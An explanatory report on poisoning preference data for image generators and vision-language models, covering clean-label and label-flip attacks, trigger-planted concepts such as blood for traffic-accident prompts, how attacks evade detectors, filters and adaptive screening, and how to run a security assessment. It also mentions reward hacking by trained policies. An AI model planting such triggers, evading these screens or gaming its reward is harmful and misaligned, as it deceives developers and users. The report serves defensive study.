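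Annotators gave similar accounts to *New Scientist*, according to HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. One said that only the most careless get caught. Another, who was promoted to look for offenders, described software that took screenshots at random. This annotator also said that managers' attitudes ranged from mild tolerance to outright prohibition. These individual accounts don't show how common the practice is.

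A dataset of "human" preferences may include AI judgments, because annotators can delegate comparisons to chatbots. An image altered to deceive the chatbot could then win a comparison that is recorded as a person's choice. Collecting several opinions on each pair would help less than usual, because annotators who consult the same chatbot are likely to make the same mistakes.

There is much less evidence of deliberate sabotage. One anonymous contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or picked the worst one on purpose. They doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. The claim is unverified, and the companies are unnamed. If it is true, false labels entered real training work, but indiscriminate sabotage mostly adds noise and is unlikely to plant a specific behaviour.

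### Stolen data and altered labels

Mercor also suffered a security breach. In March 2026, an attacker published altered versions of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI services. These versions stole login details from systems that installed them. According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data.

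Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers and mentioned unconfirmed reports that some customers' datasets had leaked. After its investigation, Mercor (2026) said the impact on customer information was "very limited" because many customers work on their own platforms.

The confirmed harm is that someone copied data. Neither of Mercor's statements mentions altered labels or gives any other sign of tampering, but they don't rule it out. To poison a dataset, an intruder would need permission to change it, which stolen login details can sometimes provide, and the changes would have to survive until training.

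A leak can still make a later attack easier. For example, if it included test questions with known answers, a dishonest annotator would know which questions to answer correctly to avoid being caught.

The same kind of attack became possible again on 21 October 2026, when LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published another malicious version, despite the protections added after March. Because the signature was valid, a company that checked it before installing would not have detected the problem. There is no evidence here that this second release reached a labelling firm.

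### No confirmed attack on image preferences

None of the studies, technical reports and news accounts described so far documents a confirmed case of someone deliberately poisoning an image-preference dataset used to train a commercial product. Most were not intended to find such cases, so the lack of one is weak evidence that it has never happened.

An attack could easily leave no obvious trace in the labels, and people may not notice the planted behaviour either. Few would complain about strawberries in a generated image of a fruit bowl, for example, whereas many ChatGPT users could recognise flattery.

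Outsiders usually can't inspect the preference data behind commercial models, and a developer who found tampering might prefer to fix it quietly. Breach notices like Mercor's cover what happened to people's personal information, so an altered preference label would not normally require one.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such an attack having happened is 20%. If the public would hear about one attack in ten, the lack of reports lowers that chance only to about 18%. If the public would hear about nine in ten, it falls to about 2%. The first case seems closer to the truth for image preferences, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the initial 20%, and nobody has good evidence for that number.

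## Tests of defences

A developer can try to stop poisoning by screening the preference pairs, processing the images before training, changing the training method, or filtering the finished model's outputs. Researchers have tested all four approaches, but with different attacks and kinds of data, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

### Screening the preference pairs

Duan and colleagues tested six detectors on BadReward's clean-label pairs. Each detector scores how unusual a pair looks and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the thresholds so that a detector would wrongly flag either 1% or 5% of pairs known to be clean.

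Four detectors work on an encoder's output. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image lies from the average, taking into account how much each feature normally varies. Isolation Forest divides the data at random and treats an image as unusual if only a few divisions separate it from the rest. The other two use the scores of a reward model trained on clean pairs, which a developer with a poisoned dataset might not have.

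| What the detector examines | Method | Poisoned pairs caught at a 1% false-positive rate | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the chosen image | Mahalanobis distance | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Features of the chosen image | Isolation Forest | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Difference between the two images' features | Mahalanobis distance | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Difference between the two images' features | Isolation Forest | 0.0% | 1.1% |
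| Score of the chosen image | Reward model | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Gap between the two images' scores | Reward model | 1.1% | 4.5% |

Flagging pairs at random would catch 1% and 5% at the two thresholds, so only two of the six detectors were clearly better than chance at both. Even the best result may overstate how well the detector works. The poisoned images in this test came from one generator, Flux.1, and the clean ones from 18, so the detector may partly have recognised Flux.1's style.

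Suppose an attacker adds 898 poisoned pairs to the 44,900 clean pairs in the Rapidata dataset, and the developer deletes everything the best detector flags:

| | No screening | 1% false-positive rate | 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs removed | 0 | 57 | 214 |
| Clean pairs removed | 0 | 449 | 2,245 |
| Poisoned pairs left | 898 | 841 | 684 |
| Poisoned share of what is left | 1.96% | 1.86% | 1.58% |

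The stricter screen deletes about ten clean pairs for every poisoned one, and about 1.6% of the remaining pairs are still poisoned. This screening may not weaken the attack much. When Duan and colleagues varied the poison rate for the strawberry attack, using images that openly showed strawberries, the reward model's average bias towards strawberries peaked at a poison rate of about 1.5%.

### Asking people again

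Developers can also have new annotators judge the preference pairs. This works well against flipped labels when the right answer is obvious. For example, if a pair marks "blue" as the better answer for a photograph of a red car, almost any new annotator will correct the label. Rechecking works less well against attacks such as RankPoison, which flip only close comparisons.

Re-annotation misses most clean-label poison because the labels are honest. In Duan and colleagues' blind study, annotators agreed with the labels of 91.67% of the clean-label pairs. They also agreed with 70.83% of the labels in pairs whose labels the attacker controlled, where the attacker's chosen image was usually the better-looking one.

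If the developer discards every disputed pair, re-annotation can increase the poison share. In the ImageReward study, two annotators agreed on about 65% of ordinary pairs. If that figure held for the Rapidata dataset, about 29,185 clean pairs and 823 poisoned ones would remain, and the poison share would rise from 2.0% to 2.7%. This estimate is rough because the two agreement rates come from different images and different ways of combining opinions. The share can rise because the attacker picks pairs with a clear winner, while most honest data contains many close calls.

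### Cropping and compressing the images

Clean-label attacks depend on small, precise pixel changes, which a developer might destroy by processing the images. Jian and Yang tested this defence on Qwen3-VL-2B with poison rates from 1% to 8%.

In one test, researchers randomly resized or cropped each poisoned image before training. The attack that makes the model identify Trump as Biden still succeeded about 90% of the time at a poison rate of 3%, and the traffic-light attack did about as well at 4%. Without this processing, the traffic-light attack had succeeded 98% of the time at a poison rate of 2%. Cropping and resizing can therefore force the attacker to supply more poisoned pairs, but they did not reliably stop the attacks.

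JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make image files smaller, helped most on the car-colour task, where the attack had limited success even at the higher poison rates. The attack on the politician's identity still worked at moderate rates, and the traffic-light attack worked once the researchers added more poisoned pairs.

Jian and Yang suggest that the pixel changes for car colour survive compression less well. JPEG's effect on colour can't alone explain the result, since the traffic-light task also involves colour. The car-colour attack was also the weakest of the three without a defence, so a smaller reduction in its strength may have been enough to make it fail.

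The researchers compressed only the poisoned images. A developer who doesn't know which images are poisoned would have to compress them all, so the high clean accuracy in these tests doesn't show how compressing the whole dataset would affect accuracy. Compression could do more harm to an image generator trained with DPO, which might learn to imitate the compression artefacts. Duan and colleagues did not report a test of compression against BadReward.

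### Why poisoned images may not look unusual

Jian and Yang also tried three outlier detectors, using two public versions of CLIP. The first, k-Distance, flags an image whose nearest neighbours are far away. SLOF compares the density of the data around an image with the density around its neighbours, and DAO makes a similar comparison that allows for the data's local complexity.

SLOF did best of the three detectors. When it flagged 10% of the images, it caught only 8.5% of the poisoned ones with the smaller encoder and 12.9% with the larger one, compared with the 10% that random flagging would have caught. The other two detectors always caught less than 1%.

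Results that far below chance mean that the poisoned images looked more ordinary than the clean ones, probably because the poisoned images resembled one another. The attacker used several altered copies of some photographs, and all the photographs for a task showed the same kind of thing, such as blue cars. A similar effect may explain why Isolation Forest did worse than chance on BadReward. Developers might do better to search for suspicious groups of similar examples than for isolated oddities.

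### TraceGuard

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a screen based on roughly this idea. They argue that a few poisoned examples can change a model only if all of them push it in the same direction, and that such examples often share a phrase or a mismatch between picture and text.

TraceGuard uses a public CLIP encoder to find each example's ten nearest neighbours, once by picture and once by text. Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of Biden so that the encoder represents it like a photograph of Trump. Its nearest neighbours by picture will be photographs of Trump with texts about Trump, but its own text is about Biden. TraceGuard measures this mismatch in several ways. It also measures how often each phrase occurs in the dataset and checks whether deleting a phrase would reduce the mismatch.

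The method combines six measurements into five rankings and counts how many of them place an example in the top 10%. It then has to decide how much to delete without knowing the poison rate. For each candidate fraction p of the dataset, it calculates the contrast c, the average count inside the suspicious group minus the average count outside it, and picks the fraction with the highest value of

p × (c − 2)

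If the contrast is 4 for the top 5%, 3.5 for the top 10% and 2.5 for the top 20%, the values are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.10, so the method starts with the top 10%. It then adjusts the group using phrases that are common inside it but rare elsewhere, or a sharp drop in the measurements.

Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones, compared with 46.9% and 23.0% for the best competing filter. The attack success rate after training on the filtered data was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 set-ups.

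Removing most of the poisoned examples did not always stop the attack. In one set-up, TraceGuard removed 91% of them, yet the attack success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test of the same attack, removing all the poisoned examples cut the success rate to 1.6%, so the 9% that TraceGuard missed were enough to sustain the attack.

TraceGuard also deleted 5% to 10% of the data in clean datasets, and 20% in a clean dataset that mixed several sources. Developers often pool preference data from several sources, so they could lose much clean data without any benefit.

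The 19 set-ups covered pictures with captions, supervised training of vision-language models, and attacks on encoders, but none used preference pairs. A preference pair has two outputs, so a developer would first have to decide which picture and text to compare.

It is uncertain how well TraceGuard would work against BadReward and DPOison-VL. It caught every poisoned example from *Shadowcast*, which uses feature collision, so it might also detect BadReward's altered images if its encoder resembles the one the attacker targeted. DPOison-VL may be harder to catch, because gradient alignment doesn't require an image of a blue car to have CLIP features similar to those of a red one. Low poison rates could also be a problem. For one attack, TraceGuard missed the poisoned examples at all four rates tested below 5%, and the main experiments on BadReward used 2%.

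### Training that limits the effect of flipped labels

Yang and colleagues, who derived the lower bound on label flips, proposed two versions of DPO that don't try to identify the flipped pairs. Both rely on the fixed gradient shift, βv, that a flip causes in log-linear DPO, where v is the difference between the two outputs' features. A flip reverses the direction of v but doesn't change its length, so the developer doesn't need to know which labels are false to calculate how much damage each flip could do.

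Trim-K deletes the K pairs whose flips could do the most damage, while Soft-Trim-K gives them less weight. Yang and colleagues prove that any attack with at most K flips can move the gradient only a limited distance from its value on the full honest dataset, which in turn limits how far the trained policy can move. The proof assumes that the policy is log-linear, that its weights stay within a fixed distance of their starting point, and that the developer knows an upper limit on the number of flips.

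The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. Take 10,000 pairs and 200 flips, and suppose a flip shifts the gradient by 0.2 for the 200 most damaging pairs and at most 0.1 for the rest. In ordinary DPO, the flips could move the average gradient by up to

200 × 0.2 / 10,000 = 0.004

After trimming, the surviving flips could move it by only 200 × 0.1 / 9,800, or about 0.002. But deleting 200 influential pairs also changes the gradient, even if all of them were honest, by up to

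(200 × 0.1 + 200 × 0.2) / 10,000 = 0.006

The total limit is therefore about 0.008, twice the limit for ordinary DPO. The limit that a developer can calculate from these damage scores is never lower than the one for ordinary DPO, because it always includes the possible harm from deleting the most influential pairs. The actual harm may be much smaller, and Yang and colleagues say their theorem does not show which method is better.

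The case for trimming therefore depends on experiments. The main experiments used 160,000 text comparisons, 30% of them flipped, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a policy trained on honest data. When the attacker flipped the most damaging pairs, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. This attack is the best case for Trim-K, which deletes exactly the pairs that the attacker flipped.

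The gain was much smaller against an attacker who chose flips to reach a particular policy. Yang and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. The penalty alone gave a divergence of 0.130. Adding Trim-K lowered it to 0.118, and adding Soft-Trim-K lowered it to 0.123.

The methods with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of labels were flipped, far more than the 2% in most image experiments. At lower rates, losing or down-weighting honest pairs and adding the penalty could do more harm than good, so a developer who expects only a few false labels might do better without these methods.

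The guarantee does not cover altered images with correct labels. It ensures that the policy stays close to one trained on the same pairs with correct labels, but in a clean-label attack the labels are already correct, so that policy would itself be poisoned. Trimming might delete some of the altered pairs, but only if their features happened to differ a lot.

### Training reward models on their own mistakes

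Bukharin and colleagues used the low-quality answers that Adv-RM found to repair text reward models. They paired each overrated answer with an ordinary one, marked the ordinary one as chosen, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and searched it for flaws again.

After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks. Policies could also train with the repaired reward models for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. Both results are encouraging, but a different search method might still find flaws.

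The researchers did not design the method for poisoned preference data, and it has no formal guarantee against it. Its search relies on disagreement between two reward models. In one of their set-ups, both models learned from the same preference pairs in a different order. If those pairs were poisoned, both models would probably overrate strawberries, and the search would find no disagreement. A second model trained on data from another source might reveal the problem.

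The search also assumes that the overrated outputs are bad. An image with unrequested strawberries can look good, so automatically marking it as rejected could train the reward model to score strawberries lower even when someone asks for them. The method also does not remove altered images from the training data, and it was not tested against clean-label attacks.

### Filtering the finished images

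Output filters check what a generator produces, so they don't depend on finding the poisoned data. Duan and colleagues tested two public filters, Q16 and the Stable Diffusion Safety Checker, on 256 images for each of their six target concepts.

Of the 256 images generated from the traffic-accident prompts, 159 (62.11%) contained blood. Q16 blocked all but 10 of these, which reduced the share to 3.91% of all images generated. But it also blocked 43 of the 97 images without blood, so it rejected 75% of all images. Of the 64 images it let through, about one in six still contained blood.

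The Safety Checker blocked only eight of the blood images, leaving the rate at 58.98%. Developers therefore can't assume that a filter for unsafe images will catch a particular unsafe concept.

Neither filter lowered the rate of any of the five harmless concepts, such as strawberries and eyeglasses, by more than 2.73 percentage points. This isn't really an error, because the filters are meant to block only unsafe images. The attack consists of making the concept appear whenever the prompt contains the trigger, and a filter that checks one image at a time can't detect that pattern.

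A developer who knew the planted concept could build a filter for it or try to erase it from the generator. Duan and colleagues discuss erasure but did not test it. They note that someone must first identify the concept or trigger, and that erasure may reduce image quality.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Few of the tests let the attacker adapt to the defence, for example by accepting a weaker effect in return for a better disguise.

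| Defence | Data used in the test | Whether the attacker could adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues' six detectors | Image preference pairs | No |
| Jian and Yang's image processing and outlier detectors | Preference pairs for vision-language models | No |
| TraceGuard | Pictures with text, but no preference pairs | Yes, with full knowledge of the method |
| Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K | Text preference pairs | In the proof, which covers any choice of up to K flips |
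| Adv-RM | Text reward models | Partly: the researchers repeated the same search on each new model |
| Output filters | Images from poisoned generators | No |

The poor results for the detectors and image processing are more worrying because the attacks had not been designed to evade these defences, yet mostly got past them. An attacker who prepared for JPEG compression might also do better on car colour.

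Li and colleagues found that attackers can weaken their own attack by adapting it to evade TraceGuard. In one case, changing both images and text cut TraceGuard's catch rate to 1%, but the attack's success without any defence also fell, from 87% to 8%. In another case, the attacker alternated between two phrasings of the planted text. This also weakened the attack, but the catch rate dropped to 13%, and success after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

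### Combining defences

Using several defences together makes sense because they fail in different cases. Re-annotation can correct labels that are plainly wrong, a search for shared patterns might find altered images, and an output filter can block some unsafe concepts whatever their origin. An attacker would have to get past all of them at once, and might have to weaken the attack to do so.

Combining detectors may still bring only modest gains. Suppose a developer combined Duan and colleagues' best detector with an equally good one that made its mistakes independently. At a 5% false-positive rate each, the two would together catch 42% of the poisoned pairs and delete almost 10% of the clean ones, lowering the poison share from 1.96% to about 1.3%. Real detectors that use similar encoders would probably miss many of the same pairs, so the improvement would be smaller.

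None of these studies tested screening, image processing, robust training and output filtering together on image preference data. The detector results cover only the share of poisoned examples caught. Duan and colleagues did not report training a generator on the pairs that survived screening, which matters because TraceGuard's results show that a small remainder of poisoned examples can sustain an attack.

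There is also no good measurement of how much honest data a combination of defences would remove. Deleting 5% of clean pairs at random might do little harm, but a detector that flags unusual images could delete most of the data on rare art styles or less photographed places. A useful experiment would train generators on the same dataset with and without poison, before and after applying the full set of defences, and let the attacker prepare for those defences. It would need to measure how often the planted concept appears and how well each generator handles unusual but honest requests.

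## How a security assessment is carried out

A security assessment tests one pipeline against attackers the developer has described in advance. Published results can guide the choice of tests but can't replace them, because the same attack has worked much better with some models, triggers and image sources than with others.

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains an image generator on 50,000 preference pairs. Staff make 40,000 of them, and outside contributors submit the other 10,000, with a limit of 100 per account. Each submission consists of a prompt and two images. Three of the developer's 50 annotators vote on each pair, and the majority decides its label. The developer uses the labels to train a reward model built on the public CLIP encoder, which stays frozen, and then trains the generator with GRPO.

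### Listing the components and describing the attacker

The developer first lists every dataset, model and service that affects training, with its supplier, exact version and the people who can change it. The list should include the test data. Wu and colleagues studied attacks on developers who use benchmark questions to generate training examples. An attack that poisoned the benchmark succeeded at least 90% of the time, even after a filter removed generated examples that were too similar to the original questions.

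The next step is to describe each attacker. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a review of attackers who cooperate, uses seven characteristics to do this. The table applies them to a contributor who wants to advertise a drink.

| Characteristic | Answer in the example |
|---|---|
| Role | Contributor with ten accounts |
| Objective | A certain brand of can appears whenever a prompt mentions a café |
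| Willingness to break the rules | Yes: one person runs all ten accounts |
| Use of feedback | Learns which pairs the developer accepts and adjusts later ones |
| Knowledge of the model | Has CLIP's parameters, but not those of the trained reward model |
| Interaction with the model | Can use the released generator, but not the reward model |
| Knowledge of the data | Knows only the pairs submitted from the ten accounts |

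The review lists eight possible roles, from data owner to client, but does not include annotator. A developer who uses the list for preference training has to add that role.

The assessment also needs to set how many pairs the attacker can supply. Ten accounts can supply 1,000 pairs, or 2% of the dataset. Most image experiments use the same rate, but the developer should base its figure on its own controls. If nothing stops one person from opening 100 accounts, the attacker could supply every outside pair, which is 20% of the dataset.

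### Choosing attacks and training comparison copies

The contributor could try a clean-label attack with altered images, or submit attractive pictures in which the can is plainly visible. A dishonest annotator could flip labels. Some threats don't require a training experiment. The developer would test its access controls to find out whether someone could replace the CLIP file or change scores on a server.

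The choice of planted concept can determine the result. Duan and colleagues checked how often each generator already produced a concept before they poisoned anything, because GRPO can't reinforce a concept that the generator never produces. A developer should test several concepts, including one that the generator already produces fairly often.

The developer then trains copies of the reward model and the generator on different versions of the data:

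| Copy | Training data | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Honest pairs only | How often cans appear after normal training |
| Unaltered | Honest pairs plus the attacker's pairs before alteration | The effect of adding more café pictures |
| Poisoned | Honest pairs plus the altered pairs | The effect of the attack |
| Screened | The poisoned data after the developer's filter | How much the filter helps |
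| Randomly reduced | The poisoned data after deleting as many pairs at random | Whether the filter does better than chance |
| Screened clean | Honest pairs after the filter | What the filter costs when there is no attack |

The random deletion comes from Li and colleagues, who used it to separate the benefit of TraceGuard's choices from the effect of training on less data. Training results vary by chance, so the developer should train each copy at least three times and count an attack as successful if it works in any of those runs.

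The clean copy has to go through the same preference training as the poisoned one. DPO and GRPO change a generator in different ways, so each would need its own clean copy, but Duan and colleagues report only one clean figure for each generator. The increases they found are too large for this to cast doubt on the attack as a whole. In a test of a weaker attack, though, an assessor without a clean copy for each method could mistake the ordinary effects of preference training for poisoning.

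### Why one measurement is not enough

The assessment needs to measure separately the reward model, the generator, how well the attack escapes notice, and performance on ordinary prompts. Duan and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium show how much the first two can differ. The middle columns give the share of comparisons in which the reward model preferred the image with the planted concept, as a range over two reward models. The last column gives the share of generated images containing the concept before and after GRPO with poisoned feedback.

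| Trigger and planted concept | Clean reward models | Poisoned reward models | Generator's images with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accident, blood | 8–26% | 90–98% | 4.7% → 92.6% |
| Attractive lady, black skin | 35–44% | 97–98% | 1.6% → 67.6% |
| CEO, bald | 35–49% | 95% | 9.4% → 64.8% |
| Fruit, strawberry | 52–56% | 98–100% | 6.3% → 89.8% |
| Cat, anime style | 38–45% | 88–91% | 0.0% → 2.0% |
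| Old, eyeglasses | 51–54% | 89–90% | 7.8% → 87.5% |

The poisoned reward models favoured anime-style cats about as reliably as eyeglasses, yet eyeglasses appeared in most images and anime-style cats rarely appeared. A developer who tested only the reward model could not have seen this difference.

A reward model's result is also hard to interpret without a clean model's result for comparison. The clean reward models preferred the picture with blood in at most 26% of comparisons. If poisoning had raised this to 50%, the poisoned model would have looked neutral even though its preferences had changed a great deal.

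Duan and colleagues also measure how strongly the reward model favours the concept:

offset = average sigmoid(score with the concept) − average sigmoid(score without it)

The offset did not reliably predict the outcome either. After poisoning, it was 0.21 to 0.28 for anime-style cats and 0.26 to 0.41 for eyeglasses, so the ranges overlap.

Testing only the finished generator can also mislead. The bias towards anime-style cats had almost no effect on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but it raised their share from 3.9% to 53.1% in SDXL trained with GRPO. Developers often reuse reward models, so one who tested only Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium might have kept the poisoned reward model and used it to train SDXL.

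Testing with ordinary prompts reveals even less. After poisoning, the average PickScore on 1,920 prompts without triggers changed by at most 0.5% for either generator. The average fell by 5% to 6% on prompts with triggers, but if these made up 1% of a general test, they would lower the overall average by only about 0.06%.

Another quality measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), improved on ordinary prompts. FID compares a set of generated images with a reference set, and lower is better. It fell by 4.5% for SDXL and 2.1% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Duan and colleagues attribute the drop to their use of reference images from Flux, which also generated many of the images in the preference data.

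### How many images to test

Suppose the developer generates one image for each of 300 different café prompts and finds no cans. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no cans in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 trials, the 95% upper bound is about 1%. It applies only to prompts like those in the test, and it assumes that the images are independent. Ten images for each of 30 prompts also make 300 images, but if the outcome depends mostly on the prompt, the test has only about 30 independent trials. The upper bound on the share of prompts that produce cans is then close to 10%.

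A developer can infer very little from the bound about an unknown trigger. If a trigger always works but occurs in only one of every 10,000 prompts, a random sample of 300 prompts has a 97% chance of missing it. The developer would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including it even once, and would still have to recognise the planted behaviour in the resulting image.

To look for unknown triggers, the developer can train a copy of the model without any outside pairs and check which objects appear more often in the normal copy's images for each topic. This doesn't require guessing the attacker's goal, but it produces false alarms. With 1,000 combinations of topic and object and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, about 50 would look suspicious by chance. The developer would have to retest the flagged combinations on new prompts.

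### AI judges as measuring instruments

Few developers could have people inspect every image from all these copies, so an AI judge usually does most of the counting. Duan and colleagues asked three models (Qwen3.7-Plus, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) whether each image contained the planted concept and used the majority answer.

Majority voting helps most if the judges make different mistakes. If each of three judges independently misses 10% of the cans, the majority misses only 2.8%. If all three miss the same cans, perhaps because those cans are small or half hidden, the majority still misses 10%. Duan and colleagues note that their judges may have disagreed about people seen from behind or from far away, where skin colour or eyeglasses are hard to make out.

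People therefore need to check a random sample of the judge's answers, including the images in which it found nothing. The sample gives the judge's hit rate, which is the share of real cans it finds, and its false-positive rate. The developer can then correct the result:

true rate ≈ (judge's rate − false-positive rate) / (hit rate − false-positive rate)

If the judge reports cans in 10% of images, finds 90% of the real ones and wrongly reports cans in 3% of images without them, the true rate of images with cans is about 8%. If it finds only half of the real cans and reports none in 300 images, the upper bound on the true rate is about 2% instead of 1%.

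The judge should not be a model that supplied rewards during training, because the generator may have learned to exploit that model's mistakes and the test would then repeat those mistakes. For a similar reason, Duan and colleagues used different language models to write their test prompts and the prompts in their poisoned pairs.

### Deciding whether the pipeline passes

The developer should set the pass marks before seeing any results. Reasonable rules for the café example might be:

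| Measurement | Test | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | One image for each of 300 new café prompts, from every copy | Fail if cans could plausibly be 5 percentage points more common than in the clean copy |
| Reward model | 300 pairs of similar images, one with a can and one without | Investigate if it prefers the can 10 points more often than the clean one does, even if the generator passes |
| Detection by staff | Altered pairs mixed into the annotators' normal work | Fail if nobody flags any, or if a flag doesn't lead staff to the contributor's other pairs |
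| Ordinary performance | 1,000 human comparisons between the clean and the screened clean copies | Reject the filter if the screened copy could plausibly be losing more than 55% of comparisons |

"Plausibly" here means within a 95% confidence interval. For the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n images, the margin of error is

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

Suppose cans appear in 12 of 300 images from the clean copy (4%) and 27 of 300 from the poisoned one (9%). The increase is 5 percentage points with a margin of 4, so the true increase could be from about 1 to 9 points, and the pipeline fails. With the filter, cans appear in 15 images (5%). The increase is now 1 point with a margin of about 3, so the upper end is just over 4 points and the pipeline passes.

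When choosing a filter, the developer should check how many poisoned pairs it catches at an acceptable false-positive rate. AUROC, a common summary metric, is the chance that a detector gives a random poisoned pair a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. The best detector that Duan and colleagues tested had a respectable AUROC of 0.81 but missed most of the poisoned pairs.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

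A filter that stops the original attack may still fail against attackers who know how it works. The developer should next give the filter's full design to a separate team and have that team prepare new poisoned pairs. Li and colleagues likewise gave their adaptive attackers complete knowledge of TraceGuard.

Duddu and colleagues call attackers "adaptive" only if they change their approach in response to feedback, and assume that any serious attacker knows the defence. The café contributor might read about the filter, then submit small batches to see which pairs it accepts and adjust later ones. A test should allow for this feedback unless the developer hides from contributors which pairs were accepted.

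Suppose the new pairs raise the share of images with cans to 11% despite the filter, so the pipeline fails again. The developer could keep improving the filter, but it would be simpler to accept prompts but not images from outsiders and generate both images in-house. The developer would then lose whatever variety the contributors' pictures added.

A system may still be vulnerable even if a skilled team fails to attack it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can do. They are writing about attacks through prompts, which testers can try by the thousand. Each poisoning attempt requires a training run, so testers can try far fewer.

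The final step is to record the remaining risk in terms that someone could later check. In the café example, the team might record that contributors can no longer supply images, that it tested three planted concepts at a poison rate of 2%, and that it did not test unknown triggers or dishonest staff. It should also name the person who accepted these risks and list the changes that would require a new assessment, such as a new supplier, encoder or training algorithm.

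### When attackers work together

An assessment that considers each attacker alone can miss a threat that needs two of them. Duddu and colleagues surveyed 40 papers in which one attack made another more effective. To find such combinations, they list what each attack produces and needs. If the first attack produces something that the second attacker needs and doesn't already have, the two attackers have a reason to cooperate.

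They tested five combinations of attacks that earlier work had not explored, and in four of them one attack helped the other. In one combination, the first attacker made copies of a model by sending it queries, and the second used the copies to work out the make-up of the original's training data. On a set of celebrity faces, the second attacker had to tell whether the proportion of one sex was 45% or 55%. Accuracy rose from 70% without the copies to at least 98% with them.

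In the fifth combination, poisoning made a model harder to copy, as expected from the method. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the copy agreed with the original 67% of the time without poisoning and 40% with it. But the poisoning also cut the original model's accuracy from 62% to 34%. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would cause much less damage, so the effect on copying might also be smaller.

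Duddu and colleagues conclude that judging risks separately can substantially underestimate harm. Their tests support this for some privacy attacks, but none of the tests involved preference data, and the researchers describe their method as a rule of thumb based on correlations.

The same reasoning applies to preference training in the café example. Suppose the contributor can't alter images convincingly and instead submits 1,000 pairs of equally attractive pictures, with a can in one picture of each pair. Honest annotators choose the can half the time, so 500 pairs favour it, 500 count against it, and the attack has no effect. A dishonest annotator working alone has only one vote in three and can't choose which pictures annotators see.

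If the two cooperate and the annotator votes on all of these pairs, the can loses only when both honest annotators reject it, which happens a quarter of the time. The can then wins 750 pairs and loses 250, a net gain of 500 for the attackers.

Assigning pairs to annotators at random removes most of this gain. With three votes per pair and 50 annotators, the dishonest annotator would see about 60 of the 1,000 pairs, and the expected net gain would drop to 30. An assessment should therefore check whether annotators can choose their own tasks. Letting them choose would seem harmless if the developer considered contributors and annotators separately.

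### Official frameworks and the law

In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues list RLHF, a form of preference training, among the stages that poisoning can affect, because its data may come from a large number of people. The passage cites Rando and Tramèr's experiment and is about language models. The taxonomy's general categories also fit image generators, but a developer has to work out what poisoned image pairs would look like.

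For datasets downloaded from the web, the taxonomy recommends that the publisher provide cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. As with downloaded reward models, this check catches only changes made after publication. The taxonomy also suggests filtering out poisoned examples, but warns that they may be very difficult to find in a large dataset.

NIST's guidance is voluntary and does not recommend how much risk to accept. Developers who follow it still have to choose their own pass marks, such as the 5-percentage-point limit in the café example.

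Two other widely used references cover poisoning as a general threat. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes poisoning training data and publishing poisoned datasets. The security organisation OWASP includes data and model poisoning in its 2025 list of the main risks to applications built on language models. Both descriptions are broad enough to include preference pairs, and a developer can use them to check its list of threats for obvious gaps.

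The European Union's AI Act is legally binding. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate protection against attacks that manipulate training data or pretrained components. The provider must meet this requirement. The provider is the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name.

Article 15 could apply to a vision-language model if it were part of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. Generating images does not by itself make a general image generator high-risk. The Act's duties take effect in stages, so a provider also has to check which date applies to its type of system. Article 15 does not prescribe a particular test for poisoned preferences.

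### What developers disclose and what outsiders can check

The developers' reports described earlier cover the quality of feedback more than its security. Meituan describes its filters and Rapidata describes its annotator tests, but neither shows how many deliberately poisoned pairs its checks would stop.

Outsiders can verify some of this when the material is public. They can download an open dataset and look for duplicate images, or train a reward model on it, as Duan and colleagues did with Rapidata's comparisons. They can also simulate attacks on published votes. They cannot check whether a company with a private dataset inspected its annotators' work or knows who supplied each image.

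Disclosure about test data can also come late. Wu and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark whose questions are hidden from the public. Its creator, Epoch AI, did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for its development until after OpenAI had announced its results on the benchmark. An outsider judging those results would have wanted to know who funded the test, though the late disclosure is not evidence of poisoning.

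Developers could let outsiders check more without publishing their data. They could report what share of preference pairs came from each type of source, or let an independent team submit harmless poisoned pairs through the normal channels and publish how many reached training. Submitting poisoned pairs would test the whole process, including whether staff respond to warnings, and would give outsiders a measured result rather than just a description of the controls.
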